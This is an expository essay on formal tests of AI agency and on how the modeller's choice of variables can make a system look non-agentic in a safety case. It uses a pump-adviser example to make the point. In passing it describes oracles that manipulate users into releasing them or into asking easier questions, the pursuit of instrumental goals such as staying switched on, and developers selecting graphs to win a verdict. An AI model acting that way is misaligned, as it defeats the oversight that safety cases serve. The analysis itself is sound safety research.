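# How the choice of model variables can make an AI system look non-agentic in a safety argument

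## Question-answering systems, human operators and the claim that a system is not an agent

In AI safety, an agent is a system that acts as if it were trying to bring about a particular outcome. Many AI systems do not look like agents because they only answer questions or make forecasts, and a person decides what to do with the output. A developer may therefore argue that such a system is safe because it is not an agent and does not pose the dangers specific to agents. Researchers have devised formal tests of agency that could support or refute this argument, but the tests are applied to a model of the system, which lists variables and states which depend on which. The result may depend on which variables the modeller includes. A test may give one result if the variables end with the AI system's answer and the opposite result if they also cover the person who acts on it, even though the system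 and the person are the same in both cases.

An *agency verdict* is a conclusion about whether a system is an agent with respect to a stated outcome. The difficult cases are *human-in-the-loop systems*, which are AI systems whose outputs affect the world only when a person, the *operator*, acts on them.

### Why build AI that only answers

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines Oracle AI, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. At about the same time Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case for "tool" AI. His main example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no quantity of its own to maximise.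 It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky also compared two programs, an agent and a tool, in a passage quoted at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay critical of the idea. Both programs begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. They may be identical until the last step, when the agent executes the action and the tool displays the calculation to a user.

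A developer who can establish that a system has no goal has far less to answer in a safety argument. Instrumental goals are subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, gaining power or becoming more capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that sufficiently intelligent goal-seeking systems will tend to acquire them even when the original goal is harmless, and that they create conflict with people, who might switch the system off or compete with it for resources. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) add in *Discovering Agents* that goal-directed behaviour can become pathological outside the conditions its designers anticipated. The developer of an agent has to answer these worries one at a time, for goals that may be hard to identify.

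*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that dangerous agency requires three properties at once: intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained simply to fit its data is not goal-directed, although one that puts twice as much weight on one class as on another does have a preference. The paper claims that removing any one of the three properties would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk.

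If that is right, the premise that a system is not an agent also removes the worry that it will use its outputs to steer events. An agent chooses outputs for their effects, while an honest predictor's outputs depend on the evidence, even when it is predicting those effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety argument for a proposed system called Scientist AI on this difference. Its guarantees cover only the predictor and do not rule out the predictor's use inside an agentic system.

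### When a person carries out the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed a perfect box around the system, with answers as the only way out, and still found a problem: "the AI can affect the world through its answers." They modelled the oracle as a reward-maximiser choosing among possible outputs, at least one of which would lead its users to release it, and such an oracle chooses that output. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same general point, that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle offers little guarantee of safety. Someone who holds that a system has no goals can still accept this whole argument, because the model assumes that the oracle is a goal-directed agent and limits only its means of acting.

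Another difficulty arises even without a hidden motive, because an answer that people act on becomes one of the causes of what it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to the forecasts. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the network forecasts 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast that would come true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody read. Its error went to zero on those forecasts but not on published ones.

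That example has a single self-fulfilling answer, but a question can have several. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the reply. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, that becomes the correct probability, and the same holds for 0.8 and 0.9. An oracle that must report one number therefore has to choose among these answers, and its choice affects the founder's future even though her question gives no basis for making it. Heitzig objects to this choice but not to the influence itself, since people consult oracles in order to be influenced by what they hear.

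This separation of influence from choice is useful because an answer can have large effects without having been selected for them. However, limiting a system to answering questions does not guarantee the separation. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise future prediction error has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate its users into asking easier questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the underlying issue earlier in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he asked whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of answering and, if so, whether it cares about them as its user would.

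*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a non-agentic predictor could be turned into an agent by software that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and executes each reply. The sequence of events could be the same if an obedient employee carried out the replies instead. Drivers already do something similar when they follow a route planner. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes them as the planner's "appendages", whose combined obedience alters traffic patterns and can make driving in an area much worse. The essay also expects users to check a tool less as they come to trust it more, and to lose the skill that checking requires. Speed is another reason to reduce human checking, because if a human accounts for half the time a decision takes, no improvement to the AI can make the process more than twice as fast.

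Still, an adviser whom people obey is not necessarily an agent. A plumber uses a wrench to fix pipes, but this is no evidence that the wrench is an agent. The operator may likewise supply the goal, and may know enough to reject a bad answer. Having somebody else carry out the action doesn't rule out that the adviser is an agent, either. If the operator contributes only movement, then whatever selected the action did so before the operator was involved. Much depends on the *operator's rule*, which is how the operator's action depends on the answer received, and on what the answer itself responds to. Stating either of these exactly requires a causal model.

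### Causal models, interventions and a pair of pumps

A *causal model* is a set of variables and a description of which ones directly affect which, and how. People usually draw it as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In an example from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, a gardener named Mr Jones decides whether to turn on a sprinkler, which affects how green the grass becomes. The graph has two variables and one arrow, from sprinkler to grass.

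An *intervention* sets a variable from outside to see what else changes. If a neighbour turns the sprinkler on, the grass grows greener, but if the neighbour paints the grass green, the sprinkler stays as it was, so the arrow runs only from the sprinkler to the grass. An intervention can also change the rule that governs a variable. Replacing the lawn with a type of grass that needs less water changes how greenness depends on watering, and Mr Jones will probably water less once he knows. A variable that represents such a rule is a *mechanism variable*, and formal tests of agency use interventions on these variables.

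A hypothetical waterworks has two pumps, exactly one of which is faulty. An AI adviser reads the sensors and names a pump, and a human operator then repairs one.

```
S ----> A ----> H ----> Y
|                       ^
+-----------------------+

S  the faulty pump: 1 or 2, each with probability 1/2
A  the pump the adviser names: the faulty one with probability 0.90
H  the pump the operator repairs: the named one with probability 0.95
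Y  the water supply: it holds if H = S and fails otherwise
```

An arrow runs from S to Y because whether a repair works depends on which pump was at fault. No arrow runs from S to H because the operator cannot see the sensors and learns about the fault only through the adviser. The adviser is right 90% of the time. The operator follows its advice 95% of the time and otherwise repairs the other pump. The supply holds if the adviser is right and the operator complies, or if the adviser is wrong and the operator deviates, so the probability that it holds is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. If the operator ignored the adviser and tossed a coin, the probability would be 0.5.

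Observing a variable and intervening on it can give quite different probabilities. When the adviser names pump 1, the supply holds with probability 0.86. If an engineer overrides the adviser and makes it display "pump 1" whatever the sensors show, the probability drops to 0.5, because the displayed answer no longer carries any information about the fault. If the intervention instead changes the operator's rule, so that the operator repairs the named pump only 5% of the time, the supply holds with probability 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14, provided the adviser goes on naming pumps as before. The probabilities in the diagram don't determine whether the adviser would do so.

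### What a safety case has to contain

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document is used only to approve a decision without scrutiny.

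*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. This list should also include the *defeater*, a consideration that would undermine a claim or a step in the reasoning.

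For the waterworks, the claim might be that the adviser is not an agent with respect to the water supply. The argument is that the adviser only names a pump and a human does every repair. As evidence, the developer offers access logs showing that the adviser has no connection to the pump controls. A possible defeater is the maintenance record, which shows that the operator repairs the named pump 95% of the time. This record is consistent with the logs, but it casts doubt on whether they support the claim.

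The argument relies on a model, even if nobody has drawn it, and the model depends on choices about which variables to include, how much detail to use, where the system ends, what span of time to cover, and which interventions to allow. Together, these choices make up the *modelling frame*. Kenton and colleagues observe that modellers often just assume a causal model "without much justification", and that failures in modelling can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis.

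### Simplification, motive and selection

Suppose the graph in the developer's safety case contains only S and A, without the operator or the water supply. This could have happened in at least three ways.

It may be an *honest simplification*, since every model omits something. The four-variable graph above has no variable for the sensor readings, although the adviser depends on them, and includes their imperfections in the 90% figure. An engineer who is responsible only for the adviser's output may end the graph there out of habit. Definitions in the technical literature can encourage this. For instance, *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) defines an oracle as agentic if it has autonomous goal-directed control, access to an environment, or both. This definition covers what the oracle can do by itself and leaves out a person who acts on its reply. That seems sensible for a theory of computation,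 but using the definition unexamined in the waterworks safety case would exclude the operator's action on the advice, which is the point in dispute.

The short graph may be a *motivated choice*. The modeller considers both the short graph and the long one, finds each defensible, and settles on the short one partly because a deployment depends on the verdict. The modeller need not intend to deceive anyone, may never notice this influence, and would sincerely defend the graph if challenged.

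Another possibility is *deliberate selection*, in which the modeller runs a test of agency on several graphs and submits only the one that gives the convenient result.

The graph and its caption can be identical in all three cases, so a reviewer who receives only the finished graph cannot tell them apart. The cases differ in which alternatives the modeller considered and whether the modeller knew the results before choosing. The modellers are also likely to respond differently to correction. An engineer who simplified honestly will presumably add the operator to the graph after seeing the maintenance record. A modeller with a stake in the outcome may find reasons why the 95% figure is irrelevant, and one who selected the graph on purpose may already have known the figure.

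## Two formal tests for whether a system is an agent

If the operator at the waterworks starts repairing the pump that the adviser did not name, and the adviser does not change its behavior, the supply holds with probability 0.14. An adviser that named pumps in order to keep the water running would start naming the healthy pump once it learned of the change. The operator would then repair the faulty one, and the probability would return to 0.86. An adviser that only reported what the sensors show would keep naming the faulty pump.

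Kenton and colleagues build their definition of an agent on this difference. In their *adaptation test*, a system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *goal-directedness score*, which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts what the system already does. This score does not depend on whether the system adapts, so the two tests can disagree about the same adviser.

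### The adaptation test

Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very effectively, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The rock looks as purposeful as the firm if they are judged only by their results.

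In the worked example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, the floor is icy, and there is cheese at one end.

```
D ----> X ----> U

D  the direction the mouse chooses
X  the square it ends up in: the chosen one with probability 0.75,
   the opposite one otherwise
U  whether it gets the cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.90
```

Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. Each variable also has a mechanism variable. D′ is the mouse's decision rule, X′ is the slipperiness of the ice, and U′ is how likely the cheese is to be in each place.

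The experimenter has to intervene on these mechanisms in a way that the mouse can learn about. Suppose the mouse runs the grid many times and adjusts its rule based on earlier runs. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left from now on, the mouse can notice, and the experimenter can observe its new rule once it has settled. If the experimenter instead waits until the mouse has settled into a habit and then pushes it into the left square on a single run, the mouse's position changes but its rule has no chance to, so the experimenter can't tell whether the mouse adapts.

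An algorithm finds the graph's edges by taking each pair of variables, holding all the others fixed, varying one of the pair and checking whether the other changes. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right and the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen square only 25% of the time. Going left then gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.70, so it learns to go left, and the algorithm draws an edge from X′ to D′. Moving the cheese also changes the mouse's rule, which gives an edge from U′ to D′.

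The mouse responds to both, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. The algorithm separates ends from means by marking an edge as *terminal* if it passes two checks. For the edge from U′ to D′, the mouse's rule must first still respond to where the cheese is likely to be when nothing further depends on getting it. Nothing in this graph depends on getting the cheese, so the edge passes. The rule must also stop responding when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. If the mouse lands in a random square whichever way it turns, it has no reason to care where the cheese is, so the edge passes this check too. The edge from X′ to D′ fails the first check, because a mouse that got cheese at the same rate in every square would stop adjusting to the ice. The experimenter makes these changes through the mechanisms too, so that the mouse can learn about them.

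Another algorithm identifies the agents from the finished graph. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters the variable's mechanism, and a utility, something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal edge leaves it. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In this example, the direction is the decision, the cheese is the utility, and the position is neither. If no mechanism responds to any other, the graph contains no agents.

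To apply this to the pump adviser, an experimenter would change the operator's rule, let the adviser learn of the change, and check whether its answers change. Suppose the adviser starts naming the healthy pump. If this response disappears once the water supply no longer depends on the repair, the repair was a means and the supply may be the end. If the response persists, the adviser was trying to influence the repair itself. If no such intervention ever changes the adviser's answers, it is not an agent with respect to the supply, however much its answers help the supply.

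The test can overturn a safety argument that relies on an ordinary causal graph. For example, one argument concerned a recommender system that picks content to maximise predicted clicks, using a model of the user's opinions before they see the content. In the graph, the user's later opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, which seemed to show that the system had no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If the developers fitted them to past data, then a change in how people react to recommendations would change the data, the predictions and the system's choice of content. The system would be adapting to the way its content shifts opinions, which they interpret as goal-directed influence. Another recommender could have the same ordinary graph but not adapt in this way.

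### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true graph, with every decision, utility and agent labelled correctly, if five conditions hold:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Its decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from those of every other agent.
- Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent responds with the best available policy in every situation.
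- An agent that faces several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule.

The condition on terminal edges comes close to assuming part of the conclusion, because the proof uses it directly to show that the procedure never labels anything else as a decision. Unless all the conditions hold, the procedure may identify agents where there are none.

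For a safety case that denies agency, missing an agent is the more serious error, and the conditions for detecting one are weaker. The graph must include the outcome that the system values, or a step towards it, and this variable must matter enough to shape the system's behaviour. The experimenter must make a change under which a different policy would be better. The system must also be able to change its policy in response, which it cannot do if the policy is frozen after training. If any of these conditions fails, the procedure can miss an agent.

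The condition on separate groups rules out some ordinary cases. In an assistance game, a robot watches a person's choices to learn what the person wants, and both have the same utility. The procedure finds the right edges between mechanisms but then assigns every decision to a single agent. It would presumably also merge an adviser and an operator who were both trying to keep the water running. Another excluded case has a leader and a follower. The leader's choice directly affects only the follower's utility, and the leader's own utility depends on what the follower chooses. The leader can still influence its own utility because the follower adapts to the leader's decision rule, but the procedure fails to identify the leader as an agent and labels its decision as chance.

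### The goal-directedness score

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions, one based on the assumption that the system pursues the goal with some level of competence and the other on the assumption that it picks among its options at random.

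```
MEG(π) = max over q in Q of
         E [ sum over decisions D of ( ln q(D | inputs to D) − ln(1/n) ) ]

π  the system's actual policy
E  the average over the situations and actions that π produces
n  the number of options at decision D
Q  the set of policies that the goal predicts
```

For each achievable level of expected utility, Q contains the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it performs. The score uses the member of Q that best predicts the system, so the goal hypothesis covers poor performers as well as perfect ones. To calculate the score, the investigator must be able to run other policies in the same environment as well as observe the system. For a single decision, each policy in Q gives an option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). The number β is 0 for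 a policy that chooses at random, large and positive for one that strongly favours better options, and negative for one that favours worse options.

The paper's own mouse can see which side the cheese is on. Its score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19 if it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and ln 2, or 0.69, if it always does. Scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

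The score cannot be negative. It is 0 for a uniformly random policy and at most the sum of ln *n* over all decisions. A policy reaches this upper bound if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They also mention a signed variant that is negative when a policy does worse than random.

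Multiplying a utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the MEG score unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the value of the cheese for a mouse that always finds it would improve the average log-probability of the prediction from −0.13 to −0.018. The mouse would seem more goal-directed merely because the units had changed. MEG lets β vary, so halving β cancels the doubling.

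If a system cannot affect a target, its score for that target is 0. Every policy then yields the same expected utility, so Q contains only the uniformly random policy, which has no advantage over chance. The proof assumes only that the graph has no causal path from the decision to the target.

An investigator who does not know the system's goal can choose a target variable and take the highest score over all utility functions of that variable, although the paper warns that the result depends heavily on the choice of variable. It also proves that if a set of intermediate variables accounts for all the dependence between the decisions and a later target, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the target. A system that is goal-directed towards the state of its environment next week must therefore be at least as goal-directed towards the state tomorrow, if tomorrow's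 state accounts for all the dependence between its decisions and next week's.

### The score in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The player starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries the player one square further up than intended. Reaching the top right earns +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The researchers calculated one score for this reward and another for the best-fitting goal found with a small neural network.

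In one experiment, the player acted at random for a varying share of the time. At 10%, the score was 2.4 for the game's reward and 26.1 for the fitted goal. The scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9 at 50%, and to 0.008 and 0.091 at 90%.

In another experiment, the player always used an optimal policy, but the goal grew from one square to four, which made it easier to reach.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the game's reward | Score for the fitted goal |
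|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the middle column falls because doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate effort when many policies would do well. The small rise at four squares does not fit this trend. The fitted score stays high because the player heads for the nearest goal squares, so it appears to pursue only those. With a single goal square, the fitted goal scores less than the true reward, which can happen because the neural network's search guarantees only a lower bound.

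The player is optimal in every row of the table, but its score for the reward it pursues drops by more than half from the first row to the third. A low score for a stated target may therefore mean only that the target is easy to achieve.

### The pump adviser's score

The adviser at the waterworks makes one decision with two options, and the target is the water supply, Y. Let *f* be the follow-rate, the probability that the operator repairs the named pump. The supply keeps going with probability *f* if the adviser names the faulty pump and 1 − *f* if it names the healthy one. A policy in Q therefore names the faulty pump with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2*f* − 1))).

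The real adviser names the faulty pump 90% of the time, so the best prediction uses the β that makes this expression equal to 0.9. For a follow-rate of 0.95, that is β = ln 9 / 0.9, or about 2.44. The score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37 nats,

out of a maximum of 0.69. The follow-rate does not appear in this sum. When the operator follows the advice less often, the adviser's choice makes less difference to the supply, but a larger β compensates exactly.

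| Follow-rate | Probability that the supply holds | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 2.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 10.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.51 | 0.508 | 109.86 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | any | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | −2.44 | 0.37 |

At a follow-rate of exactly 1/2, the operator's action is independent of the advice, so the adviser has no influence on the supply and scores 0. At any other rate it scores 0.37. The adviser therefore scores the same at a follow-rate of 51% as at 95%, even though at 51% it has almost no effect on the supply. A developer cannot lower the score by showing that the operator often refuses.

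The score also does not show that the adviser is trying to keep the water running. An adviser that only reports the sensor readings also scores 0.37, because it gives the same answers as an adviser with that goal. The score compares the goal hypothesis with random behaviour, and an honest report is not random. The adaptation test would classify the honest adviser as a non-agent with respect to the water supply.

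A related weakness of the score is that it describes behaviour only in the conditions observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring it under interventions might help. The signed variant shows how this could work for the pumps. Suppose the follow-rate falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and the adviser learns of it. An adviser that aims to protect the supply starts naming the healthy pump, and its score stays at +0.37. The honest adviser keeps naming the faulty pump, and its score falls from +0.37 to −0.37.

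### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is a *device*, a system that responds mechanically to its inputs, rather than with chance. The test gives the two hypotheses equal probability at the start and updates on the observed behaviour with Bayes' rule.

They tested this on a grid containing four coloured balloons. Devices choose each move based on their last move and what is in front of them, while agents head for a balloon with some rate of error. By this test, a system that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device. One that went straight to a balloon was almost certainly an agent, as was one that took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36. A system that set off towards one balloon and then turned to another came out as an agent if the hypotheses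 allowed goals to change along the way, and as a device otherwise.

The definition of a device matters just as much at the waterworks. Suppose that over 20 repairs, 10 for each pump, the adviser is right 9 times out of 10 for each. On the agent hypothesis, it tries to keep the supply going and has one unknown error rate. On the device hypothesis, it has a separate unknown error rate for each pump. Assume that the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, and that all error rates are too. Under the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the record then has a probability of 1/3,990 for an agent and 1/12,100 for a device, so the probability that the adviser is an agent is 0.75. If the device is instead a single rule, "name the pump with the bad readings", with one error rate, both hypotheses make identical predictions and the probability is 0.50.

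Kenton and colleagues object that the method works poorly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, as the adviser does. They also argue that it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A system may fail to achieve a goal through lack of effort or lack of ability, and MEG does not separate the two. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a system uses its abilities. The measure is the system's improvement over random behaviour, divided by the improvement it would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A result of 1 means full goal-directedness.

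They tested eight language models in March and April 2025 on tasks such as building the highest possible tower from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. They used separate subtasks to test how well each model could measure and plan. Most models did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

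This method takes the goal from the prompt, and the investigator decides how to score success and which abilities are relevant. The pump adviser's score depends on the estimate of its ability. If the sensors allow no more than 90% accuracy, the adviser scores 1. If they allow 98%, a fully committed adviser would keep the supply going with probability 0.932, and the actual adviser scores (0.86 − 0.5) / (0.932 − 0.5) = 0.83. The follow-rate again cancels out as long as it is above 1/2. Below 1/2 the score turns negative, to −0.83 in this example, because a fully committed adviser would name the healthy pump and the actual one does not.

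Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add evidence from inside the model. They cite an argument from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural measures break down when goals are coarse or underspecified and when several agents interact. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate a grid to a goal square. When they added a useless key to the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal. However, they specified the goal, the grid and the optimal route themselves, so the experiment shows how a model pursues a known goal and does not search for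 unknown ones.

The adaptation test has successors too. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of functional agency on the test. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define an agent only relative to a given causal model, a utility function and a standard of rationality, such as always choosing the best response. Under this definition, every variable is an agent for a constant utility function, because every policy is then equally good. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts. The choice of standard can determine whether a system qualifies as an agent. For example, under the best-response standard, an adviser that is right 90% of the time is not an agent with respect to the supply if the model treats a more accurate policy as available to it.

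Other recent tests do not require a goal. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) tests whether knowing a system's action improves predictions of what the system observes next. The experimenters remove the action from the predictor's input and check that its error rises. They must specify the actions and observations in advance. An adviser could pass this test by affecting a water supply that it monitors, even if it had no preference about the supply.

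In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how they process inputs. The simplest systems, such as an ordinary thermostat, only react. More complex ones have memory but follow fixed rules, and the most complex change their own rules as a result of their earlier activity. Only the most complex systems can be agents, though not all of them are. A pump adviser with a fixed rule would therefore not be an agent for any target, despite its score of 0.37. Before applying this test, the investigator must decide where the system ends and what counts as its input and output.

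*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agency, describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The test grades a system on qualities such as purpose, foresight, volition and commitment over time, and the grades serve as thresholds for managing risk. To grade purpose, evaluators check whether the system keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it, and whether its actions stay consistent from one turn to the next. Anyone applying the test at the waterworks would again have to decide beforehand whether to count the operator's repairs among the adviser's actions.

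## Does the verdict belong to the system or to the model?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their procedure depend on which variables the modeller chose. A variable is a decision, a utility or neither only relative to the other variables in the graph. If the modeller leaves out something an agent values, the procedure instead labels the variables that directly affect it as utilities. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions.

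### Three models of a thermometer

In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines which thermometer the builders produce, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. Three modellers each draw a graph of this process.

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
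| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if builders read blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. In the graph without the blueprint, the change of scale alters the thermometer directly, so the thermometer becomes the decision. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because the thermometer's mechanism variable represents how builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer in the full graph, but which thermometer they produce in the graph without the blueprint.

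The thermometer is therefore a means in one graph, a decision in another and a goal in the third, but all three modellers find an agent. The example shows that the labels can move from one variable to another, but it doesn't show that an agent can disappear. However, Kenton and colleagues say elsewhere that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers any agents.

### Mechanisms drawn and undrawn

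MacDermott and colleagues give an example, a mouse and its cheese, in which the agent does disappear. The adaptation test finds an agent if the modeller draws the example with mechanism variables, but finds none if the modeller draws essentially the same causal model without them. MacDermott and colleagues' own goal-directedness score is the same for both drawings. They object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism.

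The negative result is weak, though, because a graph without mechanism variables cannot represent a change in the mouse's rule. "No agent" here means little more than that nobody ran the test. Kenton and colleagues also show how mechanism variables can arise from repeated play, using a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and collects a reward. The modeller first draws two rounds. The program's rule for choosing in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first, and that reward depended on how the machines pay out. The modeller then removes the first round's choice and reward, which leaves a direct edge from the first round's payout rule to the second round's choosing rule. Finally, the modeller merges the two payout rules into one variable and the two choosing rules into another. The edge between these variables summarises what the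 program learns from one round to the next.

This still leaves the modeller a choice. Suppose the pump adviser records how often the water supply held after it named the pump that the sensors pointed to, and how often the supply held after it named the other pump. Its code never changes, but it mostly follows whichever practice has worked better so far and occasionally tries the other.

If a modeller leaves the record out of the graph, the adviser's rule for turning faults into answers changes when the operator's rule does, so the adaptation test identifies the adviser as an agent. If another modeller includes the record as one of the adviser's inputs, along with the sensor readings, the adviser's rule is fixed, because the same fault and record always lead to the same answer. The record does respond to events at the waterworks, but it would do so even if the adviser ignored it, so the test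 does not label it a decision either. The second modeller therefore finds no agent, although the adviser would learn to work around a contrary operator after enough repairs.

The score also depends on the choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the set of candidate goals is rich enough. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. But the score may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something that the investigator did not think to measure. For example, an adviser that chose its answers to lengthen the operator's shifts could score close to zero with respect to the water supply. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures how much evidence of goal-directedness the chosen variables provide, and that a lack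 of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the point to every measurement of agency. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each of these four conditions requires a further commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

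They illustrate the boundary between agent and environment with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. If a person uses a stick to feel and act on the world, it is natural to count the stick as part of the person, but the person may also treat it as one more object. The same choice arises for a learning program that runs on a neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and the program's best policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

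This premise is easy to accept, but it proves the least. Different boundaries pick out different systems, and a person with a stick has some properties that a person without one lacks. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a thermostat would behave the same if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, but the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. So the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. The risk for a safety case is that a developer establishes a claim about the adviser alone and then reports it as a claim about the adviser and operator together.

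The condition about the source of action separates a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on the adaptation test, which detects whether a policy responds to its consequences, not where an action originates. A bird that flapped by a fixed reflex would be the source of its movements and would still fail the test. They also claim that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another plausible choice rules it out. The thermometer is not such a case, since it contains an agent in all three graphs. The adviser with the record is one if both graphs of it are plausible, but they do not say what makes a choice of variables plausible. They overstate the point when they write that the conclusion rests "entirely" on the variables, because the experiment determines the result once the modeller has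 chosen them.

The premise about goals is stronger, because any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Some further principle must therefore separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of that principle arbitrary.

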